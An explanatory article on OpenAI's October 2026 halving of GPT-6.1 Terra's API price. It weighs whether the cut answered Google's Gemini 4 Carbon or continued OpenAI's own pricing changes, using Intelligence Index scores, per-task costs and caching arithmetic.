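# OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra price cut and the competition with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026

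## The models, prices and rankings of late October 2026

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, the third of the four models in its range, at no more than half the price of the previous Terra. Two days later Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place on the Intelligence Index, a composite score of AI models' abilities published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 29 October the business news site PYMNTS wrote that OpenAI had "answered" by halving its price.

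The price cut has at least two other possible explanations. OpenAI had already lowered the price of another model in September, so the Terra cut may have been the next step in the company's own plan. Terra is also not OpenAI's best model, and its buyers may have been paying less for a less capable one.

### How developers pay for a model

A language model works in tokens, units of text or image data that are often a short word or part of a longer one. Developers who build a model into their own software use an application programming interface (API) and pay the API price, quoted in dollars per million tokens. ChatGPT subscribers pay a monthly fee instead, so a cut in the API price affects them only indirectly. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*, the same usage allowance covers more tasks with the new Terra than with the old one.

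Developers pay separately for what the model reads and what it writes. Input tokens include the developer's instructions, the user's question and any attached documents. Output tokens make up the model's response. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google both charged five times as much per output token as per input token on their leading models.

A third price covers cached input, which the provider has recently processed and kept. It matters most for agents, models that work through a job in many steps and resend much of the same material at each step. Providers discount that repeated material heavily, though some charge extra to store it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's top model, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists a 90% discount for reading from the cache and a 25% premium for writing to it.

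Caching can make a request much cheaper. GPT-6.1 Sol, the model one tier above Terra, cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with a 95% discount on cached input, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). If an agent sends Sol 100,000 tokens and gets 10,000 back, with nothing in the cache, the input costs 20 cents and the output 10 cents. If 80,000 of the input tokens are already cached, the input costs 4.8 cents and the total falls from 30 cents to 14.8, excluding any charge for storing new material in the cache.

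The number of output tokens depends partly on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works on a problem before it answers. OpenAI's settings run from none to max. The tokens a model generates while working count as output, so more effort usually means a larger bill as well as a better result. When it launched version 5 of its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at max, but cost about ten times as much per task at max ($10.04 against $0.98). A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the effort setting. The scores below are for each model's highest setting at the time of testing.

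Models differ in how many tokens they use, so a price list alone does not show which is cheaper to run. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) added per-task measures to version 4.1 of its index, including cost per task, the weighted average cost of running one of the index's tasks. The firm calculates this from the token counts that providers report and its own live measurements of how often each model's input comes from the cache.

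A model with lower token prices can cost more per task. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a standard price of $4 for input and $20 for output, 40% of GPT-6 Astra's $10 and $50. But Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) puts Argon's cost per task at $3.98 on standard pricing and Astra's at $3.26. Argon averaged 62,000 output tokens per task and Astra 27,000.

### OpenAI's four tiers

OpenAI sells its models in four tiers, named in Latin after the stars, the sun, the earth and the moon. Astra is the most capable and expensive, followed by Sol, Terra and Luna, the cheapest. The number before the name marks the generation. OpenAI does not update all the tiers at once, so in late October its newest Astra was still GPT-6 while its newest Sol and Terra were GPT-6.1. OpenAI measures the price cut against GPT-6.1 Terra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra.

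Descriptions of Terra's place in OpenAI's range differ. *GPT-6.1 Terra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page of the price tracker ModelIndex.ai, calls it OpenAI's "mid-tier" model. Box, a cloud storage company, says in its developer documentation that GPT-5.6 Terra roughly corresponds to the "mini" models of earlier GPT-5 families, which suggests a model smaller than mid-tier. OpenAI presents the new Terra as a fast and efficient model for everyday office work. Its main selling point is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software by looking at the screen, for instance to copy invoice details into an accounting program.

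OpenAI's claim of a 50% cut refers to "standard" API prices. ModelIndex.ai also lists a lower rate for batch jobs that run in the background and a higher one for priority service.

### Timeline

- **29 September:** OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol, then seven days old, with GPT-6.1 Sol.
- **30 September:** Google gave selected users access to Gemini 4 Argon, its first proprietary model in over seven months to rank above its lighter Flash line.
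- **13 October:** Google opened Argon to the public.
- **26 October:** OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra. Schenck (2026), in *GPT-6.1 Terra makes a strong case for being OpenAI's best bang*, covered the release for Android Authority the same afternoon.
- **27 October:** Artificial Analysis replaced version 4 of the Intelligence Index with version 5.
- **28 October:** Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon. Access went at first only to selected cyber defenders, as Levytam (2026), in *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Tops AI Intelligence Ranking*, noted a day later.
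- **29 October:** PYMNTS published its report that OpenAI had answered Google.

### How the Intelligence Index works

The ranking that Carbon topped is based on a weighted average of test results. Version 5 uses nine evaluations across four areas (knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge), and each area counts for a quarter of the score. Artificial Analysis gives the size and scoring of each evaluation on its methodology page.

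| Area | Evaluation | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce documents for 91 tasks in simulated business projects that last several weeks | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Complete 657 workflows across business apps, with no credit for a task if it breaks a safety rule | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer 100 questions about long professional documents | 5% |
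| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Make 132 changes to open-source software that a maintainer would accept | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Carry out 66 tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out 70 scientific research tasks on the command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve 40 research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer 3,000 factual questions, or admit to not knowing | 15% |
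| | HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 expert questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge | 10% |

Most of these tests yield a percentage, which goes into the average unchanged, but AA-Briefcase yields an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. AI judges score each piece of work against a checklist and also compare pieces in pairs, and the firm calculates the rating from the results. To fit the rating into the index, it subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. When version 5 launched, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest rating, 1812, which becomes 0.656 and earns 9.8 of the 15 points available. The judges are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the firm uses a panel of three to limit any bias towards a judge's own model family.

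Ten of AA-Omniscience's 15 points reward correct answers. The other five depend on the hallucination rate, which is how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have admitted that it did not know. Argon's rate was 4% and Astra's was 50%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). That gives Argon 4.8 of the five points and Astra 2.5, so Google's model gained 2.3 index points over Astra from its lower hallucination rate alone.

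Version 5 is the first version of the index to draw most of its weight (60%) from evaluations with private test sets or unpublished answers. Public questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memory more than ability. Cognition, the company behind FrontierCode, keeps its tasks private for this reason.

The index is also limited mainly to English text, and although some of its tests include images, Artificial Analysis measures visual reasoning separately. None of the nine evaluations is a dedicated test of operating software by sight. OpenAI used another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, to demonstrate that skill in Terra, so the index may understate Terra's value to the customers OpenAI had in mind.

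On 27 October, the first day of version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57. GPT-6.1 Sol had 55. Anthropic and OpenAI models held the first five places, and Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Gemini 4 Carbon entered the following day with 59.

A one-point gap at the top of the index is small. Each of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science is worth about a fifth of an index point, so a model could close that gap by solving five more of them. On 27 October, Opus 5.5 led on only three of the nine evaluations, Astra led on two, and four other models, including Argon, led on one each.

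By 17 November, Carbon had lost first place to Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra was second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A day later, Google's Gemini 4 Neon entered in third place with a score of 61, one point above Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

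### Why scores from versions 4 and 5 cannot be compared

Terra came out on the last day of version 4, and Carbon on the second day of version 5. Version 4.3.2, the last release of version 4, had ten evaluations, listed in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*. For version 5, the firm dropped three of them, added FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, and replaced or revised three more. It deliberately made some of the revised tests harder. The physics test, for example, now leaves out 30 problems that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts.

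Three models have results on both versions:

| Model | Score, v4.3 | Score, v5 | Cost per task, v4.3 | Cost per task, v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | $3.26 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | 55 | $0.72 | $1.27 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (standard price) | 53 | 50 | $3.98 | $7.68 |

Argon and Astra were tied on version 4 but seven points apart on version 5. Since one score fell while the other rose, no fixed adjustment can convert version 4 scores into version 5 scores.

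Costs changed even more. The models' prices per token stayed the same, but the average cost per task rose by 76% for Sol, 91% for Astra and 93% for Argon because the new set of tasks takes more tokens to complete. Costs from different versions therefore shouldn't be compared. On version 5, Terra cost $0.96 per task and Sol cost $1.27, but comparing Terra's figure with Sol's old one of $0.72 would make Terra look more expensive.

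The same problem arises within version 4. At its launch on 3 September, Astra scored 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3 later that month, Astra's score became 53, level with Fable 5.1 and about six points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Version 5 scores have also changed slightly. In November, Carbon scored 60 and Opus 5.5 scored 59, each a point higher than in October. The methodology page now lists version 5.0.1, and that revision may be the cause.

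GPT-6.1 Terra scored 48 at launch, on version 4.3.2. That score can be compared with the 53 of Astra and Argon, the 52 of GPT-6.1 Sol and the 42 of GPT-5.6 Terra. Carbon's 59 comes from a different test, so the 11-point difference is not a valid comparison of Terra and Carbon.

The written announcement for version 5 of the index gives no overall score for Terra, but it lists Sol third at 55, so Terra can have scored no higher than that. Terra was among the ten highest-scoring models shown and was the cheapest of them to run. It scored 42% on FrontierCode, an important part of the index, matching GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which cost far more, and finishing four points behind Opus 5.5.

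## The view that OpenAI was answering Google

The idea that OpenAI cut Terra's price in reply to Google comes from PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* (2026). In the highlights at the top of the article, PYMNTS reported Carbon's first place on the Intelligence Index, then wrote that OpenAI "answered by halving the price of its mid-tier model."

The highlights contain no evidence that OpenAI was responding to Google, such as a remark from an OpenAI executive. "Answered" may be little more than a transition between news items. The same sentence continues with Moonshot, a Chinese AI company that had adapted its main model for financial research, and the highlights then cover voice models from Block and Rime and small free models from Nvidia and Liquid AI. PYMNTS made a weaker connection in the article's one-line description, writing that Google released Carbon "while"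 OpenAI cut its price.

The word does fit a view of the market that PYMNTS already held. *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, which PYMNTS had published by August, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their token prices within six weeks. Anyone who sees the industry that way will tend to read a price cut by one of the three as a move against the other two.

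Carbon alone is a weak explanation for the price cut, because Google announced Carbon two days after Terra came out. The view is more plausible if OpenAI was responding to the whole Gemini 4 range, which began with Argon on 30 September.

### Argon and the half-price launch

Before Argon, Google was well behind. Its previous model above the Flash line, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 30 on version 4.3 of the index, and the lighter Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 41. Argon scored 53, level with OpenAI's Astra. Artificial Analysis said Google was "back as one of the top three labs".

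Argon also did well at the kind of work OpenAI intended Terra to do. It came first on AutomationBench-AA, which tests workflows across business apps, with 78% against 71% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 57%, two points behind Astra and up from about 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates business projects, Argon met 65% of the checklist requirements, the highest share Artificial Analysis had recorded, but it scored much lower on presentation than on analysis.

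Google launched Argon at half price, charging $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens instead of $4 and $20. It also discounted cached input by 95%, up from 90% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. At those prices, Argon matched Astra's score for $1.99 per task, about 60% of Astra's $3.26.

That advantage depended on the promotion, because at the standard price Argon cost more per task than Astra. Google promised the discount for at least a month and gave no end date. When Terra came out, Argon had been on public sale for only 13 days.

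However, OpenAI already had a cheaper model that performed almost as well. GPT-6.1 Sol, released the day before Argon, scored 52 and cost $0.72 per task. Even at half price, Argon cost about 2.7 times as much as Sol and scored one point higher. Google had undercut OpenAI's most expensive model, but OpenAI did not need a new Terra to stay ahead of Argon on cost.

### Carbon's first place

Carbon was a much larger step. It scored 59 on version 5 of the index, nine points above Argon and one above Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis placed it first on four of the nine evaluations: HLE-Diamond (expert questions), Terminal-Bench-Science, AA-Omniscience (factual questions) and AutomationBench-AA. Those four make up 45% of the index.

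Carbon led Opus 5.5 because it was more likely to say when it did not know an answer. Its hallucination rate was 11%, against 50% for both Opus 5.5 and Astra, and this difference accounted for about two index points. Without that advantage, Carbon would have been roughly level with Astra and about a point behind Opus 5.5. A low rate of wrong guesses helps customers who cannot check every answer, but it is a narrow basis for ranking one model above another on general ability.

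Artificial Analysis also publishes a Coding Agent Index, which tests models together with the software that directs their coding work. Carbon scored 59 with Google's Antigravity tool, three points behind Opus 5.5 with Anthropic's Claude Code. Artificial Analysis still singled out the result as an improvement, since Google had historically done badly in coding.

Carbon also did not lead in knowledge work overall. It came first on AutomationBench-AA, but that test counts for only 5% of the index. On AA-Briefcase, which counts for 15%, its rating of 1609 was 126 points above Argon's but below those of several models with lower overall scores, including Grok 4.7 and Muse Wonder. The gap between Carbon and the AA-Briefcase leader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, is worth about 1.5 index points.

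Carbon took first place on version 5 from an Anthropic model, so OpenAI did not hold first place when Carbon arrived. The Tom's Hardware headline for *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) describes Carbon as "narrowly beating Claude Opus 5.5". It also describes Carbon as the frontier model least likely to hallucinate, although Argon's hallucination rate was lower.

The table compares the main models on price and score. Artificial Analysis used Google's standard prices, so the costs at Google's introductory prices are half the published figures. The Opus 5.5 token price follows from OpenAI's statement that Terra costs a quarter as much per token.

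| Model | Score, v5 | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per task, v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, standard price | 59 | $4 / $20 | $7.76 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, introductory price | 59 | $2 / $10 | $3.88 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $4 / $20 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $10 / $50 | about $6.25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $2 / $10 | $1.27 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, introductory price | 50 | $2 / $10 | $3.84 |
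| GPT-6.1 Terra | 55 at most | $1 / $5 | $0.96 |

At its standard price, Carbon was about 23% cheaper per task than Opus 5.5, mainly because it used 123,000 output tokens per task, compared with 173,000 for Opus 5.5. It was also about a quarter more expensive than Astra. At the introductory price, Carbon was cheaper than Astra, and its token prices matched Sol's. Carbon still cost about three times as much to run as Sol because it used so many more tokens.

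Few customers could take up the offer in October. Google at first admitted only selected cybersecurity defenders, through its restricted Fairwind program. On 10 November, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, announced general access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Consumers needed a Google AI Ultra subscription, which started at $99.99 a month in the United States, according to Franzen (2026), in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*. TrustList's *Google opens Gemini 4 Carbon to paying developers at $2 and $10* reported that the half-price offer was due to end on 30 November.

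When PYMNTS published its article, a company looking for a model to process invoices could buy Terra but not Carbon, which was not yet on general sale. PYMNTS itself described Carbon as a model built to find and fix security flaws, whereas OpenAI was selling Terra for office work. Terra was not losing customers to Carbon in October, but OpenAI could still have been reacting to it, since companies often set prices with their rivals' next releases in mind.

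### Why a company might reply with a lower price

A company can win business without having the highest-ranked model. A developer who wants to automate invoices needs a model that handles invoices reliably. Once several models can do that, the developer has little reason to pay more for one that is also better at research physics, and will choose the cheapest. Constellation Research's *The most important LLM benchmark today* argued in the summer that price was fast becoming the most valuable benchmark for language models. One of its examples was Google's launch of Gemini 3.7 Flash at a promotional price due to last until January 2027.

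The models that can win on these terms are on the cost-performance frontier, meaning that no other model scores as high for less money. OpenAI used almost the same term when it launched Terra, saying the model "continues to advance the cost-intelligence frontier".

Google used temporary discounts to undercut OpenAI's best model, Astra, twice within a month, taking it off that frontier each time. On version 4.3, Argon at half price matched Astra's score at a lower cost. On version 5, the discounted Carbon scored higher than Astra and cost less. At standard prices, Astra would have stayed on the frontier both times.

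OpenAI could not quickly reply with a better model. Schenck noted that unspecified concerns had interfered with its plans to launch GPT-6.1 Astra. A cheap and capable Terra let OpenAI compete elsewhere in the market. Terra's token prices were half the discounted price of either Gemini 4 model, and on version 5 it cost a quarter as much per task as discounted Argon. OpenAI could also present Terra as a substitute for its own flagship. It reported that Terra matched Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer tasks, at a tenth of the price per token.

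Google's lighter models may support this reading better than Argon or Carbon do. On version 4.3 of the index, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 42 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 41. Google had almost caught OpenAI's third-tier model with a model from its own cheaper line, which gave OpenAI a plausible motive to make the next Terra stronger and cut its price. The new model scored 48, which restored a clear lead. However, OpenAI would have had much the same motive if another company had been one point behind.

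The main difficulty with this view is that OpenAI cut the price of Terra, while Argon and Carbon competed most directly with Astra. The obvious reply to Google would have been to cut Astra's price, but OpenAI left it at $10 and $50. OpenAI may have judged that Sol already served customers who found Astra too expensive, but in that case Sol was the answer to Google, and OpenAI had released it before Argon appeared.

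OpenAI's announcement also shows that the company was interested in Anthropic's customers. OpenAI compared Terra at max effort with Claude Opus 5.5 on Agents' Last Exam and reported that Terra cost about a ninth as much per task. That comparison makes commercial sense regardless of what Google was doing, because Opus 5.5 was the highest-scoring model on general sale at the time and was expensive to run.

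AI model prices have also been falling for years. PYMNTS's August article cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. When prices fall that fast, a company that halves the price of an ageing product may only be keeping up with the market.

### A rival that sells OpenAI's models

Google was also about to become one of OpenAI's distributors. On 21 October, five days before the Terra launch, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Brings Its Frontier AI Models to Google Cloud* (2026) reported a partnership that would let Google's cloud customers use OpenAI's leading models and its coding tool, Codex.

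The deal could have increased price competition. Businesses that can buy Gemini and GPT models from the same cloud provider can compare and switch between them more easily, which gives OpenAI a reason to keep its prices visibly lower. The deal also gave the two companies a shared interest, since Google presumably earns something when its cloud customers use OpenAI's models. A cheaper OpenAI model could take business from Gemini while bringing some to Google Cloud, so describing the price cut as an answer to Google oversimplifies their competition.

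### How other outlets explained the cut

Most of the launch coverage explained Terra's price by comparing it with OpenAI's other models. Schenck, writing in Android Authority on the day of the release, presented the price as a gain in efficiency. He placed Terra between Sol and Luna in OpenAI's range, slightly cheaper than Sol, with similar performance. He did not mention Google as a competitor.

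The next day EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets GPT-6.1 Terra API Input Price at $1 Per Million Tokens* (2026) compared Terra's prices with those of GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. It gave OpenAI's own reason for the lower price, that cheaper tokens could make high-volume automation more practical. 최's *오픈AI, API 가격 50% 낮춘 'GPT-6.1 테라' 공개* (2026), written for the South Korean site iNews24, likewise described Terra as designed to handle large amounts of office work at lower cost. It compared Terra only with OpenAI's other models and, like the EconoTimes article, did not mention Google.

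In SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Terra for faster, better-performing AI agents*, Wheatley (2026) measured the price cut against GPT-5.6 Terra's price and described the new model as a compromise for simpler tasks that do not require Sol.

This coverage is weaker evidence against PYMNTS than it first appears. All four articles came out before Google announced Carbon, so none could have presented Terra as a reply to it. They could have mentioned Argon, which had been on public sale for two weeks, but they drew heavily on OpenAI's announcement, and several repeat the same benchmark results from it. Their agreement mostly reflects how OpenAI presented the launch, and a company cutting prices under pressure from a rival would have little reason to say so.

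One outlet did attribute the cut to competition, but named different competitors. In *Anthropic交表同日，OpenAI新模型价格砍半*, published in the Chinese financial daily Yicai, 吕 (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had halved Terra's price on the same day Anthropic filed for its stock market listing. 吕 calls Anthropic OpenAI's biggest competitor and does not mention Google. 吕 also argues that pressure from open-source models had led OpenAI to cut prices more aggressively since 2025, and that the company wanted to win high-volume business tasks while investors watched how well it turned computing power into revenue.

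吕 avoids PYMNTS's problem with dates, since the filing and the price cut fell on the same day. That doesn't prove a link either, because OpenAI must have prepared the model and its price well before 26 October. But the article shows that competition from at least two rivals besides Google could explain the cut.

On the day Google announced Carbon, the French IT publication LeMagIT wrote in the opening summary of *OpenAI casse les prix de GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026) that OpenAI was continuing an aggressive pricing strategy.

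## The view that OpenAI was continuing its own price cuts

OpenAI's price lists support LeMagIT's description. The company cut the price of at least one of its tiers four times between 30 July and 29 September 2026, and the GPT-6.1 Terra cut was the fifth. OpenAI explained the first cut at length, saying it had made its models cheaper to run and was passing on the savings. If it continued to do so through the autumn, that would explain Terra's price without any outside trigger.

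### Terra's price from July to October

OpenAI first announced a price for Terra in June, in a preview of the GPT-5.6 family quoted by Willison (2026). The model went on sale in July at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. On 30 July OpenAI cut both rates by 20%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that the cut came three weeks after launch, while AI companies often wait months to lower prices.

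The table follows Terra through both reductions. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price for cache writes, which store input for later reuse.

| Price per million tokens | GPT-5.6 Terra at launch, July | GPT-5.6 Terra from 30 July | GPT-6.1 Terra, 26 October | October cut | Total cut since launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $2.50 | $2.00 | $1.00 | 50% | 60% |
| Cached input | $0.25 | $0.20 | $0.05 | 75% | 80% |
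| Cache writes | $3.13 | $2.50 | $1.25 | 50% | 60% |
| Output | $15.00 | $12.00 | $5.00 | 58% | 67% |

In July OpenAI cut the price of a model that customers were already using, so their bills fell without any effort. In October it introduced a new model at a lower price and left the old model's price unchanged. OpenAI's rate card for ChatGPT Enterprise, which charges large customers by the token, lists GPT-6.1 Terra at $1 and $5 and still lists GPT-5.6 Terra at $2 and $12. A company that had built its software on the old Terra had to switch models, and presumably test the new one, before it saved anything.

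Nothing suggests that the October price was temporary. The rate card marks GPT-5.6 Sol's price as promotional, but not Terra's. Google's half-price rates for its Gemini 4 models, by contrast, were introductory.

### Why "half" was the headline

OpenAI described the new Terra as 50% cheaper than both GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Its prices for input, cached input and output are exactly half of Sol's. Compared with the old Terra, only the prices for input and cache writes are exactly half, and the others fell by more. EconoTimes was one of the few outlets to point out that the reductions varied by type of token.

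The larger savings come from two changes in how OpenAI sets its prices. Output cost six times as much as input on GPT-5.6 Terra, but it costs five times as much on all the GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models on the rate card. If OpenAI had kept the old ratio, GPT-6.1 Terra's output would cost $6 instead of $5. OpenAI also cut the price of cached input from a tenth of the input price on the GPT-5.6 models to a twentieth on GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra. Because Terra's input price also halved, its cached rate is now a quarter of what it was.

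"Half" understates the saving more for some work than for others. If Terra reads a 10,000-token invoice and writes a 200-token summary, with nothing in the cache, the price falls 51%, from 2.24 cents to 1.1 cents. If an agent rereads a million cached tokens over the course of a job, caches 50,000 new ones and writes 20,000, the price falls 62%, from 56.5 cents to 21.3 cents. Both calculations assume that the old and new models use the same number of tokens for the same job.

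The second kind of work was becoming more important to OpenAI. In *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote that agentic work through Codex, the company's coding tool, made up 99.8% of the output tokens OpenAI itself used each week. OpenAI's staff are not typical customers, but if the company expects others to go the same way, it has good reason to charge little for repeated input.

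Terra also has prices above and below the standard rates. Customers who can wait pay half through the batch and "flex" services, $0.50 for input and $2.50 for output, according to *GPT-6.1 Terra API Pricing & Speed*. Those who want faster answers pay double, $2 and $10. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from the GPT-5.6 period, also lists the old Terra at half and double its standard rates, so the October cut applied to every level of service. Fast mode on the new Terra costs no more for input than standard service on the old one, and $2 less for output.

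Some customers pay more than the headline rates. TrustList's *GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026) lists a surcharge on prompts above 272,000 input tokens. For the whole request, the input and cache rates double and the output rate rises by half. OpenAI had applied the same multipliers to long prompts on GPT-5.6 Terra. Writing material to the cache costs $2.50 if it is kept for 12 hours, twice the price for 30 minutes.

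### Price changes in the rest of the range

OpenAI changed the prices of its other tiers several times before it came back to Terra:

| Date | Change | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Cut GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% | $1.00 to $0.20 | $6.00 to $1.20 |
| 21 August | Put GPT-5.6 Sol on a promotional price | $5 to $4 | $30 to $20 |
| 3 September | Launched GPT-6 Astra above Sol | $10 | $50 |
| 22 September | Launched GPT-6 Sol at half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 to $2 | $20 to $10 |
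| 29 September | Replaced it with GPT-6.1 Sol and halved the cached rate | $2, unchanged | $10, unchanged |

The word "half" in the September row is relative to the August price, which AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes as a promotion that would run until at least 21 November. Compared with Sol's original price, given in *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, GPT-6 Sol was 60% cheaper for input and 67% cheaper for output. Terra's price fell by the same percentages between July and October, so Terra again cost half as much as Sol, as it had at the GPT-5.6 launch.

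In between, the relation did not hold. From 22 September, GPT-6 Sol cost the same per input token as GPT-5.6 Terra, an older model from a lower tier, and $2 less per million output tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol was also much more capable, scoring 52 on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, ten points above GPT-5.6 Terra. A developer comparing the two had little reason to choose Terra unless it was faster or finished the job in far fewer tokens.

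This is the best evidence that Terra's October price followed from OpenAI's own price list. Once Sol cost $2 and $10, a new Terra had to cost well under that to be worth selling, and OpenAI had priced Terra at half of Sol before. OpenAI also introduced Sol's price eight days before Google gave anyone outside the company access to Gemini 4 Argon. However, this leaves open why OpenAI made Sol so cheap.

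The Enterprise rate card lists GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest tier, at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, which is 50% and 58% below GPT-5.6 Luna. Terra's input and output prices fell by the same percentages. The two models have different costs and rivals, so identical cuts would be unlikely if OpenAI had set each price separately to meet a competitor. It seems more likely that OpenAI applied one rule across a generation of models.

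GPT-6 Astra's price does not fit this view. Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI's flagship at 2.5 times Sol's promotional price. Even compared with Sol's original price, Astra cost twice as much for input and two-thirds more for output. The increase was larger for GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a specialist model that OpenAI offers to approved life-science organizations. It is listed at $15 for input and $75 for output, three times as much as the GPT-5.5 version.

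So OpenAI was widening its price range rather than making all of its AI cheaper. At the GPT-5.6 launch, its most expensive general model cost five times as much per token as its cheapest. Once Astra was the most expensive and GPT-6 Luna the cheapest, the multiple was 100. Customers who needed the best model paid more than before, while those who could use a lower tier paid much less. Terra's cut was part of this pattern, whereas OpenAI has publicly described a general fall in prices.

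### How OpenAI explained the July cuts

OpenAI presented the July reductions as the result of engineering. It wrote in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) that GPT-5.6 had "helped make itself more efficient to run" and that the company was passing the gains on to customers. A more technical OpenAI post from the day before, *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), describes the work in detail, most of which concerns inference, the process of running a finished model to produce answers.

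The first change was to load balancing, the way OpenAI divides requests among its machines. If some processors are overloaded while others sit idle, the company pays for hardware it isn't using. Engineers used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze live traffic, find imbalances they had missed and test new ways of routing requests. OpenAI wrote that this change alone "dramatically reduced" the cost of serving its models, but gave no figure.

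The second change was to the kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on graphics processors. Sol looked for calculations that the system could do in advance, do in parallel or skip, and rewrote the kernels accordingly. These rewrites and other kernel improvements together lowered the total cost of serving by 20%. OpenAI also built tools to check that the new kernels' arithmetic was correct.

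OpenAI's third improvement was to speculative decoding. A large model normally needs a full pass to produce each token. With speculative decoding, a small "draft" model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so each correct guess saves a pass. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the design of its own draft model and supervised its training, which made token generation more than 15% more efficient.

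OpenAI also tuned its servers to different kinds of work. Reading a long document takes one burst of heavy computation, while writing a long answer requires reading stored results repeatedly, and the best settings for one are poor for the other. Engineers had too many combinations to try systematically, but Sol could propose and test settings, which let OpenAI choose them for each type of workload. OpenAI gave no figure for this saving either.

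The remaining changes were to the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and keeps track of a long job. The harness now adds new material only at the end of the record, so everything earlier stays identical and the system can reuse it from the cache. It loads tool descriptions only when the model needs them, and by default it cuts off any tool's output at 10,000 tokens. As an example of how much such work can help, Friar said that better handling of context and earlier reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

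Harness improvements reduce the number of tokens a job takes, which lowers the customer's bill even if the price per token stays the same. Only the savings in inference give OpenAI room to charge less per token, so those are the savings to compare with the price cuts.

A 20% saving in serving costs matches Terra's 20% price cut but is too small to explain Luna's 80% cut. Even if the gain from speculative decoding came entirely on top of that saving, the two would lower the cost of generating a token by only about 30%. Either the improvements without published figures were very large, or OpenAI had been making a wide margin on Luna and gave most of it up.

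The July price cuts also didn't match the savings OpenAI had described. OpenAI said Sol had improved its own draft model, so at least some of the measured savings applied to Sol, but on 30 July it cut the prices of Terra and Luna and left Sol's unchanged. Sol's customers could instead pay double for answers up to 2.5 times faster. Lower costs made the July cuts possible, but OpenAI had other reasons for choosing which customers would benefit.

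Reporters at the time suggested some of those reasons. Axios said that cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI had been considering price cuts since June and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called costs "a huge issue" for customers. It also noted that Anthropic's mid-tier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost $3 and $15, more than Terra after the cut. eWeek's *OpenAI Responds to AI Cost Pressure With Deep GPT-5.6 Price Cuts* (2026) also presented the cuts in its headline as a response to cost pressure.

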